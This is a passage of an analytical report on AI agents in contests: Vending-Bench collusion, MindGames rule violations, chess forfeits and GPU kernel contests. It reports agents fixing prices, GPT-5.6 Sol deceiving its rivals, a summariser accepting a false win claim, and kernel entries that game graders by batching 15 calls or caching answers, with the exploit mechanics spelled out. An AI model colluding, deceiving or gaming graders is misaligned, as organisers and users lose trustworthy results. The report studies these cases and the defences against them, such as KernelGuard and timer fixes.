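| Chess | DeepSeek's bot was a "real achievement" | DeepSeek won by using Stockfish |

The summariser seems to have treated what the agents wrote in the chat as true. If Sage had let the summariser choose the winner of the games contest, Opus 4.1 would probably have won with a false claim, whether or not the falsehood was deliberate.

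Sage's rules became more specific over time. In June 2026, staff again asked agents to play games, but told the agents to choose their own moves and not to use code or cheats, because many had used solvers the week before. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) includes this opening message. The summary of the week under these rules mentions no violations, but it may have omitted some, since the chess summary didn't mention Stockfish.

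#### Challenges that agents set for each other

Another contest, held in February 2026, had 12 agents take turns setting challenges they expected to win. AI Digest's *Challenge each other* covers only the first day and is also model-written, so its details are less certain than those in the staff posts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, set a speed test and won it by three seconds. The goal told agents to pick challenges that suited them, so choosing a speed test was not rigging.

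Submission times broke ties, and agents adapted to that too. Claude Opus 4.6 had built solutions to two challenges three days before they were due to start. Several agents submitted an essay before that challenge's official start, which may have been a violation or confusion about the schedule. Whether the early preparation was gaming depends on whether the challenge setters wanted to measure speed or only needed a way to separate equal entries.

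One failure was clearly a mistake. A poetry challenge allowed eight to ten syllables per line, and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to follow the rule by running its own check on its poem. The program it used miscounted the syllables and approved the poem, although ten lines were too long.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to TechFeed, each model starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. They know their rivals are AIs, but they don't know which models, because the agents use human pseudonyms.

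Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the basic test's instruction: "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" after one year. Given that goal, some models have repeatedly agreed on prices with their competitors. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water.

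#### Who proposed the agreements

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the most detailed account, covering five Arena runs with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but Andon Labs found this didn't fully explain the difference.

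In its reasoning during one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price-fixing agreement after all. It noted that this could pass as "market stabilization", but the instructions had left it unsure whether the competition's rules allowed such an agreement.

#### Deceiving rivals

In a later round, in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol misled its rivals. It persuaded them to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Each bottle cost $1.50, so Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent profit per bottle for a chance to take its rivals' customers.

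Sol won the round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) ranks Opus 5 first with $11,182, its average from a different test in which each model runs a business alone. Sol's narrow win doesn't show that the broken agreement helped it win, because a year of trading involves many other decisions.

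#### Gaming or compliance?

An agent that fixes prices is following the instruction to do "whatever it takes", read literally. It is gaming the specification only if Andon Labs wanted something the instruction leaves out, such as a business that stays within the law. Andon Labs does call collusion misbehaviour, but it also uses the test to see how models behave under pressure to make money, and a prompt listing every forbidden tactic would be less useful for that. The agreements are therefore better described as compliance with a reckless instruction than as gaming. They are still not acceptable, since an employee given the same instruction would be expected to obey the law.

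Sol's broken promise is harder to judge by the same standard. Its rivals were entitled to feel cheated, but the price cut undermined a cartel, which competition law is meant to do. An organiser who wanted honest agents would object to the lie, while one who only wanted low prices for customers might welcome the outcome.

The instruction doesn't fully explain the behaviour in either case. GPT-5.5 refused every price agreement in the five runs and still finished ahead of Fable 5, so a model could do well without colluding. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, so it did not take "whatever it takes" literally. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the offences that are easiest to detect. Another possibility is that it treats fraud as more clearly wrong than an informal understanding about prices. Forbidding price agreements in the prompt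 would help separate compliance from disobedience, because an agent that still proposed them would be disobeying its instructions.

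## Tournament logs: illegal moves, format errors and who profits from them

Unlike Colosseum's forum, the MindGames competition, held for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, left a record of what its software rejected. Teams entered 944 agents in four text games, and software checked every move. In *MINDGAMES*, Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues (2026) analyse the results and publish the logs of 29,571 games, which contain the agents' exact words, including those the games rejected.

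### Four games and the moves they accept

The 76 teams could revise their agents during an open first stage, from July to October 2025. For the final stage, in October and November, the organisers froze the entries and reset the ratings. One division admitted only small open models, with fewer than nine billion parameters, and the other had no limit.

- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields. Whoever sends more units takes a field, and whoever takes more fields wins the round.
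- In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, which programs had also played in a 2004 tournament, three players chat and then each decides whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the others. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.
- In Codenames, two teams of two race to find their own words on a board of 25. One partner knows which words they are and gives a one-word clue with a number, and the other guesses.
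- In Secret Mafia, two of the six players are secretly killers. They choose a victim each night, and by day all the survivors discuss and vote on whom to eliminate.

Wang and colleagues call the set of all texts an agent could write *A*, and the smaller set that a game accepts from a particular player at a particular moment the admissible actions. In Blotto, "[A7 B7 C6]" is admissible. "[A8 B8 C8]" has the right form but spends 24 units, more than the limit, so it is a rule violation. "Seven each to A and B, six to C" describes a legal move in a form the software can't read, so it is a format error. The admissible set can change during play. In Secret Mafia, a vote against player 3 is valid only while player 3 is still in the game.

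### How often moves failed

The table shows the share of games in which at least one player made an error that the organisers recorded.

| Game | First stage | Final stage | Most common error in the final stage | Result of an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | 77.9% | 50.3% | Invalid move | Two in a row in a vote eliminate the player; the software corrects invalid doctor and detective moves |
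| Codenames | 85.4% | 38.6% | Clue that gives away a word | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5% | 8.5% | Unreadable allocation | One retry, then a loss |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0% | None recorded | The software substitutes "cooperate" |

These percentages exaggerate some of the differences between games, because a game with more players has more chances to go wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely for every player, Secret Mafia's 50.3% would require each player to err in only 11% of games. The equivalent figure would be about 4% for Blotto and about 22% for Codenames, where only the two clue-givers can make the recorded error, so giving a legal clue was the hardest task by this measure.

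Codenames is also the task where cheating is hardest to rule out, because giving away a word would help a partner if nobody checked. The game's opening message bans clues that contain a word on the board, but mentions an instant loss only for guessing one particular word, the assassin. An agent might therefore have known the rule without knowing the penalty. It could also have broken the rule by accident, since the ban, read literally, covers "human" when "man" is on the board. Wang and colleagues describe the illegal clues only as direct reveals of hidden words and don't examine the agents' reasons.

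In Secret Mafia, they blame the errors on agents losing track of who was still alive. This fits the 45 games in which a doctor tried to protect an eliminated player. It fits less well with their own breakdown, which attributes 79.7% of the game's final-stage failures to text the software couldn't read, a mistake that even an agent with a perfect memory could make. The instructions may have contributed, because the opening message gives the killers' voting format as "[Player X]" and then lists the valid targets as "[0]", "[1]" and so on. The software may have accepted both formats, but agents had no way of knowing whether it did.

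The small-model agent from the team Odyssean accounted for most of the 125 errors recorded in Blotto's final stage. It forfeited 77 of its 79 games. Only 11 of the 125 errors were illegal allocations, so at least 66 of Odyssean's forfeits were format errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that formatting remained a problem for agents in the final stage, but without this one agent, format errors would have affected at most 3.4% of Blotto games, compared with 10.4% in the first stage. Odyssean had trained its model on examples chosen to teach the correct format, so the most likely cause is a small fault in the agent's output.

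Some of the fall in errors between the stages probably came from weak entrants dropping out. Only the teams that qualified reached the final stage, and the number of agents fell from 399 to 55 in Secret Mafia and from 232 to 47 in Blotto. Teams did improve their agents, but the fall in errors doesn't show that agents learned to follow rules.

### The perfect record in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The same Odyssean agent has no recorded errors in 152 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the software could not have recorded any, because it turned every invalid decision into cooperation and continued the game. The format may also have been easier for the agent, since a decision needs only a rival's number and one of two words.

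Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the zero results partly from this default. It shows that no game broke down, but not how many moves the software had to supply. They don't report that number, although anyone could count the substitutions in the published logs. Some omissions may have been deliberate, since players learn from the opening message that there is a default, and an agent that wanted to cooperate could reasonably have left its decision out.

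A default move also affects who wins. Suppose an agent tries to defect but writes its decision in the wrong format, so the software makes it cooperate. A rival that defects against it then gets 5 points instead of 1, and the agent that made the error gets 0 instead of 1. The final scores make that agent look trusting, although it had tried to defect.

### How ranks come to reward other players' errors

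Wang and colleagues' main finding is that agents can gain rating from other agents' errors. When one player's invalid move ends a game, the rating system records a win for the other side, even though it hasn't outplayed anyone. An agent's rank therefore depends both on how well it plays and on how often it is still in the game when another agent fails.

When an illegal move means a loss, the weaker of two agents can come out ahead because the stronger one forfeits games. Suppose agents A and B play each other 100 times. A makes an illegal move in 30 of the games, and B never makes one. A wins 70% of the 70 games they finish, which is 49. B wins the other 21 and gets 30 more from A's forfeits, so B comes out ahead by 51 to 49.

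If the organiser instead allows one retry, and A corrects itself in 20 of the 30 cases, A wins 63 of the 90 finished games and B has 37 wins in total. Neither agent plays any better than before, but the order has reversed because the organiser chose a different error rule.

Matchmaking adds to the problem, because an agent that forfeits nearly every game gives the most wins to whichever opponent it meets most often. This happened in the small-model division of Blotto, where 71 of Odyssean's 77 forfeits went to Corleone. Corleone won about 73 of its 183 games, so it won only about two of the 112 in which nobody forfeited. The forfeits raised its overall win rate to 39.9%, fairly close to the 48.1% that the agent ranked above it achieved without any forfeit wins.

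Corleone still finished only fourth of five in Blotto, because the competition ranked agents by TrueSkill rather than win rate. TrueSkill is a rating system that changes an agent's rating more when a result is more surprising, so beating an opponent that always loses adds little. This limits the benefit of free wins against weak opponents, but much less against strong ones. If a highly rated agent forfeits because of a missing bracket, the result counts as an upset and the winner's rating rises a lot.

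#### Codenames and Secret Mafia

In Codenames, an illegal clue also loses the game for the clue-giver's partner. Wang and colleagues list how many games each agent saw end through an "opponent's" error, but the figures only add up if partners' errors are included. The five agents in the small-model division caused 43 forfeits and witnessed 129, exactly three for each forfeit, and one of the three other players in a game is always the partner of the player who erred. With random seating, about a third of the witnessed forfeits were therefore losses for the witnessing agent. Errors still distorted the ranking, but the other agents gained less from them than they would have if every error had been an opponent's.

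Wang and colleagues consider the problem worst in Secret Mafia, where they say error survival mostly determines the ranking. For each of the top four small-model agents, another player made an error in all but one of their games. Many games also ended early, after fewer than three turns on average instead of the usual eight to twelve.

However, errors occurred at almost the same rate in the games of all four leading agents, so they can't easily explain the order among them. These agents' win rates ranged from 46% to 73%. The agent in third place made no errors, yet it finished behind one that made errors in 4 games and another that made them in 10. Errors do much more to explain the gap between these four and the next agent, from the team Order of the Phoenix, which made errors in 111 of its 132 games and won 13.6%. The ranking may therefore partly reflect skill, but each leading agent had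 only one game without errors, which is too few to check, so Wang and colleagues are right to call the ranking preliminary.

They suggest a rule of thumb for other contests. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length, a high rank mostly shows that an agent survives other agents' failures. These thresholds come from only four games, so they can prompt a look at the logs but aren't a firm test. They also recommend publishing each agent's forfeits and its opponents' forfeits next to its rank, which is easier to defend.

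#### Collecting wins from weak opponents

None of the errors described so far benefited the agent that made them, but the first stage of MindGames did include a case of gaming. The organisers kept some simple agents online at all times so that entrants would always have an opponent. The rules allowed entrants to inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating the weaker of these agents, which defeated the purpose of the rating.

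Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether anyone planned it. Any planning was probably done by people, since teams decided when to run their agents and the agents played whoever they met. For the final stage, the organisers mostly matched entrants against each other, kept the ratings of their own agents fixed and required more games.

### Illegal moves in chess

In August 2025, Google launched Kaggle Game Arena, a site where language models play games against each other. Its first event was a chess tournament. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the models had no outside tools and no list of legal moves. A model that tried an illegal move got three retries and forfeited the game if they all failed.

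Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, reports that Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games against OpenAI's o3, none of which lasted more than eight moves. Only one of that day's four matches had more checkmates than forfeits. Over the whole event, however, most games ended in checkmate, according to The Spectator's *llm chess*. In the wider competition on the site, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, attribute 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to illegal moves.

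Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* recommends games as tests because they give "a clear, unambiguous signal of success". The result does show who won, but if most of a model's losses are forfeits, wins against it reveal little about how well its opponents play chess. The 78% figure is also for an older model. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that the Gemini 3 models play much better than the 2.5 generation.

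Kimi K2's failures look like a lack of ability. Pinhata describes how it played known openings well, then made mistakes about where pieces were or how they moved. Three retries are little help to a model that is tracking the wrong position. *LLM Chess* (2025) makes such failures easier to diagnose by letting a model ask for the board and a list of legal moves before it chooses. If a model has the list and still plays something else, a lack of chess knowledge can't explain the error, and the likelier causes are inattention or trouble with the format. The project's leaderboard, *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, also reports faulty replies per 1,000 moves separately from wins.

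In another chess contest for language models, AIcrowd's *Rules Update & Clarifications* requires both a move and a short explanation, but only the move affects the score. A low rate of illegal moves there does not show whether agents gave the required explanations.

### What reduced the errors

The MindGames team In2AI came first in the combined ranking for Blotto, Codenames and the Prisoner's Dilemma in both divisions. It trained its small model with a validator, a program that checks whether a move is correctly formatted and legal. When a move failed, the validator ended the practice game and recorded the kind of failure, and the training penalised the model. In the final stage of the small-model division, the agent made no errors in 98 Blotto games and gave an illegal clue in 4 of 69 Codenames games.

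The team STARS used constrained output, which forces the text into a fixed template as the model writes it, instead of retraining its model. A template can guarantee that an allocation is readable but not that it is legal, since an illegal allocation like "[A8 B8 C8]" would also fit. STARS therefore also had the model write short programs to work out legal allocations and test possible clues. It made no errors in 105 Blotto games but gave illegal clues in 17 of its 69 Codenames games, possibly because of a gap in the clue test. The test is described as comparing clues with the assassin and the other team's words, but the rule covers every word on the board. If the description is complete, the test missed the team's own words, which a clue-giver has the most reason to reveal.

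These results don't prove that validators or templates prevented errors. RLGaming, which placed third in the same division, trained its model on example games and used neither, yet it made no errors in 243 Blotto games and gave illegal clues in 6 of 69 Codenames games. The teams also differed in their models, prompts and training. The detailed accounts come from teams that wrote reports, and most of those teams were successful, so some agents that did badly may also have had validators.

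Lou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing the same model with and without a program that checks whether a move is legal. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the program and, during test play, used the error from each rejected move to revise the code. During a match, the model proposes a move and the program checks it. If the program finds the move illegal, the model gets a warning and tries again.

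The finished checkers allowed no illegal moves in test runs of 145 games. Learning a checker took one round for Colonel Blotto and 64 for standard chess, so an agent like Odyssean's could have avoided its forfeits with little extra work. In matches at 16 two-player games, the model with a checker won 64.8% of the time against the same model without one. It also beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 56.3% to 38.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no checker, so the smaller model may have won some of those matches because of the larger model's illegal moves rather than by playing better.

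Lou and colleagues left out nine games that agents play in free text, including Mafia and Codenames, the two with the most errors in MindGames. Even in simple games, their checker can miss violations because it learns from the moves that the game rejects. If the written rules forbid a move but the software accepts it, the checker will accept it too.

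## Live programming contests: fast code that does not do the work

In contests for fast code, the grader checks that a program gives the right answer and then measures how long it takes. An agent can submit a program that legitimately passes the correctness check but cheats on the timing, which makes its score false. A checker that rejects illegal moves is little help here, because every answer is legal and correct.

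### How a kernel contest works

GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI systems. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply matrices. GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, holds contests on a platform called KernelBot to write the fastest kernel. GPU MODE's *Getting Started* says that entrants send their code to a bot on the chat service Discord, and the bot runs it on the platform's own machines. Each type of GPU has a separate ranking, because a kernel that is fast on one may be slow on another. Only entries that give correct results can compete on speed.

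*KernelBot* (Zhang, Sirovatka and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 25,000 submissions in the first two contests. The organisers publish all entries after each contest, and the evaluation code is public from the start. Entrants and their agents can therefore see exactly how the grader checks and times their work.

Many entrants now use coding agents. In *Auto-research with codex*, the entrant sankalp describes using OpenAI's Codex to write a kernel 232 times as fast as the baseline in a GPU MODE contest. The contests often don't make clear how much of an entry is the agent's work. A kernel contest at the 2026 MLSys conference addressed this by having two modes. The modes differed in how much the human did, according to SyFI (2026), a University of Washington research group that won there.

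### Fifteen problems in one call

From November 2025 to February 2026, GPU MODE and the chip maker NVIDIA held a contest for kernels that use NVFP4, a four-bit number format. The last of its four challenges was grouped matrix multiplication, in which a GPU multiplies several pairs of matrices at once. An agent wrote one of the entries, which GPU MODE (2026) examined in an analysis dated 9 March.

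A single call to such a kernel takes only tens of microseconds, or millionths of a second. The grader therefore timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. That is a sensible way to time something so short, as long as each call solves its own problem, but this entry solved all 15 problems in one call. A proposed repair to the grader by the programmer nataliakokoromyti, in *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, describes the steps:

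1. During its first 15 calls, the entry recorded each input and its result.
2. It merged the 15 problems into a single job for the GPU.
3. When the first input came round again, it ran the merged job. For the other 14, it returned stored results and the GPU did nothing.

The results were correct, so the correctness test did not detect the trick. It worked because the grader reused the same 15 inputs in every round. In ordinary use, a kernel usually can't start on its next 14 inputs because it hasn't received them yet.

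GPU MODE measured the effect on the four test cases. K is one of the matrix dimensions, and all times are in microseconds.

| Case | K | One honest call | One call solving all 15 | Divided by 15 | False speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trick forced on) | 7,168 | 55.49 | 770.43 | 51.36 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 39.23 | 345.98 | 23.07 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 21.34 | 126.98 | 8.47 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 1,536 | 18.75 | 72.51 | 4.83 | 3.88 |

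In the second case, an honest call took 39.23 microseconds. The call that did all the work took 345.98 microseconds, which the grader divided by 15 to get 23.07. This made the entry look 1.7 times as fast as it was (39.23 / 23.07).

The GPU did solve all 15 problems, and starting one job instead of 15 is enough to explain the time saved. GPU MODE found that starting a job takes about 19.5 microseconds, however small the job is, so avoiding 14 starts would save up to 273 microseconds. In the second case, 15 separate calls would have taken about 588 microseconds, and the merged job took about 242 less. The figure of 23.07 microseconds is therefore a real average time per problem, but for a different task, in which 15 problems arrive together.

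The trick could have a large effect on the ranking. Entrants report their scores in this challenge as a geometric mean over the cases, and by GPU MODE's figures the trick would have cut that mean from about 30 microseconds to about 15. *nvfp4 group gemm* reports coming sixth with about 23.8 microseconds, and *GPU MODE NVFP4 Blackwell Challenge* reports coming 42nd with 38.46. Halving the 42nd-place score would have put it ahead of the sixth-place one.

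### The switch in the code

The entry turned the trick off when K was above 4,096, which is true only of the first case. GPU MODE describes this condition as a way to avoid merging where it would hurt, and took it as evidence that the agent was using the trick on purpose. The inference is reasonable, because an accidental flaw would normally affect every case, and an agent that uses a trick only where it helps has presumably worked out how it affects the score.

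The condition shows that the agent was tuning its code to the measured time, but not that it knew the organisers would object. Good kernels often treat large and small inputs differently, and GPU MODE's own guide describes kernel writing as optimising for a particular set of inputs. The limit also doesn't quite separate the cases where the trick helped from those where it hurt. When GPU MODE forced the trick on in the first case, it still produced a false speedup of 8%. The agent may have set the limit from a noisy measurement or a rough guess.

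The rest of the code is more revealing because it merges 15 problems and returns 14 stored answers, which matches the grader's timing loop exactly and has no obvious purpose outside it. According to nataliakokoromyti, the exploit also had a fallback for a grader that gave it fresh copies of the inputs. It would recognise the new inputs by their shapes, collect all 15 and still start only one job. A legitimate kernel would have no use for this fallback. There is no evidence of what the agent's owner asked for, and the same file could have come from an agent told to find a faster kernel or from one told to find a hole in the timer.

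### What the rules forbade

NVIDIA's official rules don't mention timing, stored results or the use of AI. Under the rules, only individuals may enter, and NVIDIA's judges choose the winners. Their decisions are final. NVIDIA may disqualify anyone involved in tampering, fraud or other actions that, in its sole opinion, affect the fairness or integrity of the contest. First prize in each challenge was a computer worth $3,999 and a conference pass worth $1,200.

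A judge could easily have disqualified the entry under the fairness clause. But that clause mainly gives NVIDIA a power, so an agent reading it before the contest would not have learned that each call must do its own work. The organisers could have added such a rule in the separate problem statements they gave out on Discord. Under the official rules alone, the entry was specification gaming if "tampering" means interfering with the contest's systems, and a rule violation if it means anything that spoils the comparison.

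Here the software checked every entry, but the text included very little about what the check was for. This is almost the opposite of Circle's hackathon, where the text had many precise requirements and the platform checked none of them when agents posted. Some newer benchmarks document their checks more fully. *CANN Bench* (2026), a test of agent-written kernels for another kind of AI chip, includes its defences against reward hacking in its specification. For example, an entry earns credit for speed only if the submitted kernel itself is shown to run on the chip.

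### Repairing the timer

The discussion of nataliakokoromyti's repair, which began nine days after the challenge closed, shows why organisers can't simply check everything. An earlier proposal to copy and shuffle the inputs would have defeated a program that recognised each input by its identity in memory, but not the fallback that recognised inputs by shape.

The new proposal timed each call separately, made the grader wait for the GPU to finish before the next call, and checked each result immediately. Its author expected the waiting to add about 5 microseconds per call. Another programmer, G-structure, tried it on a legitimate kernel, and the measured time rose from about 23 microseconds to about 266. Most of the measured time would then be overhead from the grader. With the same 243 microseconds added to every entry, kernels that take 23 and 38 microseconds would be timed at 266 and 281.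 The second would appear only 6% slower, and ordinary measurement noise could reverse their order.

G-structure suggested a faster check. The grader calculates a short fingerprint from a sample of the output values after a call returns, and again after all the calls have finished. If the two fingerprints differ, the entry wrote its answer after the call had returned. The check added only about 14% to the measured time, and the grader would need to run it on only one or two random calls in each round.

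The fingerprint catches an entry that collects all the inputs and does the work at the end. By itself, it would not catch the simpler trick of doing all the work in the first call, because those answers don't change afterwards. To prevent that, the grader has to keep the first call from accessing the later inputs.

### An eigensolver with a memory

Fresh copies are not enough if they contain the same numbers, as another GPU MODE contest showed in July 2026. The task was eigendecomposition, a standard calculation that breaks a matrix down into characteristic directions and a scaling factor for each. One entry took first place with a time of 1,203 microseconds, compared with 7,100 for second place. Twinkle, the agent that wrote the entry, explains how it worked in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, a post on its owner's blog.

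Before starting the timer, the grader gave each entry copies of the test matrices and checked the answers. Twinkle's entry solved these matrices properly and stored each result under a label made from the matrix's shape and 256 of its values. The timed calls used the same matrices, so the entry read the 256 values, found the label and returned the stored result. The grader cleared the GPU's own fast memory between rounds, but this did not erase results the program had saved elsewhere.

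Here the GPU had finished the work before timing began, unlike in the NVFP4 contest, where it did the work during the timed period. Most of the 1,203 microseconds went to looking up the label. Twinkle's best legitimate solver took 29,932 microseconds, about 25 times as long, and its owner's remaining public entry ranked 27th with 39,976 microseconds. The stored version was also unsafe as a general program, because two different matrices could share the same 256 values, and the program would then return the answer for the wrong matrix.

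By its own account, Twinkle had been asked to improve a leaderboard score. After days of work on the mathematics, it read the grader closely and found that the quickest way to improve the score was to exploit the timer. This fits deliberate exploitation better than the other explanations for a broken specification. But the account is retrospective, and the post thanks another person for contributing to "this experiment", so people may have had more to do with the idea than the account suggests.

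Twinkle says that whether the entry was cheating depends on the contract. A service that often receives the same matrix should store the answer, and 1,203 microseconds would then be a useful figure. In this contest, the other serious entries were solving each matrix during the timed call, so comparing their times with this one was meaningless. The entry was no longer in the ranking by the time the post appeared.

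Twinkle's legitimate solver also comes close to gaming the checker. One group of test matrices had nearly all its scaling factors very close to 1 or −1. The solver recognised such matrices and returned two central values for the whole group, which was accurate enough to pass. This took about 8.4 milliseconds, compared with more than 100 for a general method. It is probably fair, since the program examines each matrix and does real work on it, but a strict organiser could object that the solver gives only as much accuracy as the checker requires.

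Twinkle proposes using a new matrix for every timed call. If the grader repeats a matrix, even a secret one, the first timed call could store the answer for the rest. New matrices would make stored answers useless, so the grader would not need to search the code for them. An entry could still collect 15 new problems and solve them together at the end, so a grader that times calls in groups would also need something like G-structure's fingerprint.

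### KernelGuard

Repairing each hole in the timer is slow and only helps once someone has found it. KernelGuard instead screens the submissions. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, a paper by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes KernelGuard's three layers.

The first layer is a set of fixed rules, based on expert knowledge, that look for suspicious patterns in the code. The second compares the score with a physical limit. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate such a limit from how much arithmetic a task needs, how much data it moves and the chip's top speeds. For example, if a kernel has to read 4 gigabytes and the memory can deliver 8,000 gigabytes per second, an honest run can't take less than half a millisecond. The third layer is a language model that investigates entries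 using tools. When the model reports a new trick with high confidence, KernelGuard turns the finding into a fixed rule, which costs less to run and is easier for people to check.

A check against the physical limit can catch impossible scores, but it would probably have missed the NVFP4 trick. The GPU did all the arithmetic and moved all the data within the timed period, so even the false average of 23.07 microseconds was physically possible. Catching an entry like that requires inspecting its code.

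#### The fall in hacked submissions

Baslak and colleagues tested KernelGuard in three live contests to write kernels for AMD chips. Before it was switched on, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. The two periods together lasted 32 days.

With so many submissions, chance can't plausibly explain a ninefold fall. How much of it KernelGuard caused is less clear, as is whether cheating itself fell that much. The figures count only recognised hacks. If an agent's entry is rejected and a revised version gets past the detector, the figures will include one hack and one clean submission. If no hacks were missed in the first period, about 1,260 unrecognised hacks in the second would bring the rate back to 3.45%.

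Missed hacks seem to be a real concern, because other tests show that hacks that pass correctness tests are common in this sort of work. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a report on a benchmark called GSO in which models speed up existing software, found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests did not catch. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of an optimising agent's submissions on their own kernel problems. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 3.45% from the AMD contests, which included human entrants and many ordinary submissions from people improving their code step by step.

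The entrants may also have changed. Baslak and colleagues count submissions rather than people, and an agent running in a loop can submit hundreds of times. If a few such agents produced much of the first total and then stopped, the rate would have fallen even without KernelGuard. Entrants may also behave differently late in a contest, when they are refining kernels that already work.

Switching KernelGuard on at different times in the three contests would help separate its effect from these changes. The organisers could also secretly submit known hacks to see how many get through, and have people inspect a random sample of the entries that passed. Without such figures, the result is good evidence that KernelGuard removed many recognisable hacks, but much weaker evidence about how many remained.

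The detector's code is also public. *KernelGuard*, by SinatrasC, shows how to check a single file with one command, and the package includes a server that coding agents can use as a tool. An honest entrant can use the detector to avoid accidental violations, but an agent trying to cheat can keep rewriting its code until the fixed rules find nothing before submitting it to the organiser.

### An honest entry flagged as a hack

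A detector can also reject honest work. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, Johnson describes attempting a METR kernel challenge in which Claude reviews submissions for reward hacking. Johnson, who was also working with Claude, added an ordinary tuning setting that controls how a kernel overlaps calculations with memory reads. The code passed the correctness tests, and Claude wrote in its review that the code was legitimate and that it had found no evidence of reward hacking. The system then flagged the entry for reward hacking and barred it from the leaderboard.

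The change did not speed up the code. The flagged version processed about 423,000 elements per second, slightly fewer than Johnson's baseline of about 430,000. The contradiction between the review and the verdict suggests that the error may have come from the step that turned the review into a verdict, rather than from Claude's judgement of the code. This is one entrant's account of one challenge, which GPU MODE did not run, so it does not show how often KernelGuard makes such errors.

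False alarms matter more as cheating becomes rarer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest submissions. In the AMD contests' second period, it would have flagged about 408 honest submissions. There were only 152 known hacks, so most of the flagged entries would have been honest. In the first period, there would have been about 1,369 false alarms and 4,889 hacks. A detector that discourages cheating can therefore end up flagging mostly honest submissions without becoming less accurate.

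Kernel code makes the problem worse because good and bad techniques can look alike. Twinkle's honest solver also kept things between calls, such as the working memory for each matrix size, to avoid setting it up again, but it did not store any answers. A rule against keeping anything between calls would have caught both the cheating version and the honest one. Besides its default mode, KernelGuard has a stricter one that SinatrasC describes as "higher-recall", meaning that it should miss fewer hacks. Such a mode usually raises more false alarms, so it is better suited to choosing entries for a person to read than to disqualifying them automatically.

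An odd score can also come from faulty equipment. KernelBot's published data include a warning that measurements for one NVFP4 challenge became unreliable midway through the contest, so the organisers opened a second leaderboard on other machines. An organiser who treats every surprising time as a hack may blame an entrant for a fault in the grader's hardware.

### Disputed entries in Parameter Golf

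OpenAI faced similar decisions in Parameter Golf, a contest in spring 2026 to train the best small language model. The model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight powerful GPUs. The score measured how well the model predicted text it had not been trained on. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents.

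The contest's terms state that OpenAI will not accept submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means". Read literally, that could exclude most of the entries, but OpenAI welcomed the agents and credited them with making it easier to take part. The clause was probably standard wording against mass entries, written without coding agents in mind. A person can guess that from how the organisers behave, but an agent that takes the terms at face value might conclude that it should not enter.

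One of the disputed entries that OpenAI describes kept training the model during the test. Learning from a passage before predicting it would be cheating, since the model would then know the answers. This entry learned from each passage only after its predictions had been scored, and it started afresh with each new document. OpenAI ruled it valid. OpenAI also accepted a disputed entry that needed sample text to help compress the model and had the trained model write that text itself. OpenAI says both entries needed careful review.

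The order of its steps distinguished the first entry from the cheats, and a general ban on learning during the test would have excluded it along with them. OpenAI could look at such details because it judged and reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard. It couldn't read all the submissions by hand when hundreds arrived in a day, so it built a triage bot with Codex that flagged entries for people to review. A false alarm from the bot takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't bar an honest entrant.

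Delay was still a problem because agents could see an entry's high score before they could see that it was invalid. When an entry outside the guidelines scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and kept using it. They may not have set out to cheat, since an approach near the top of a public ranking looks like one that the organiser accepts.

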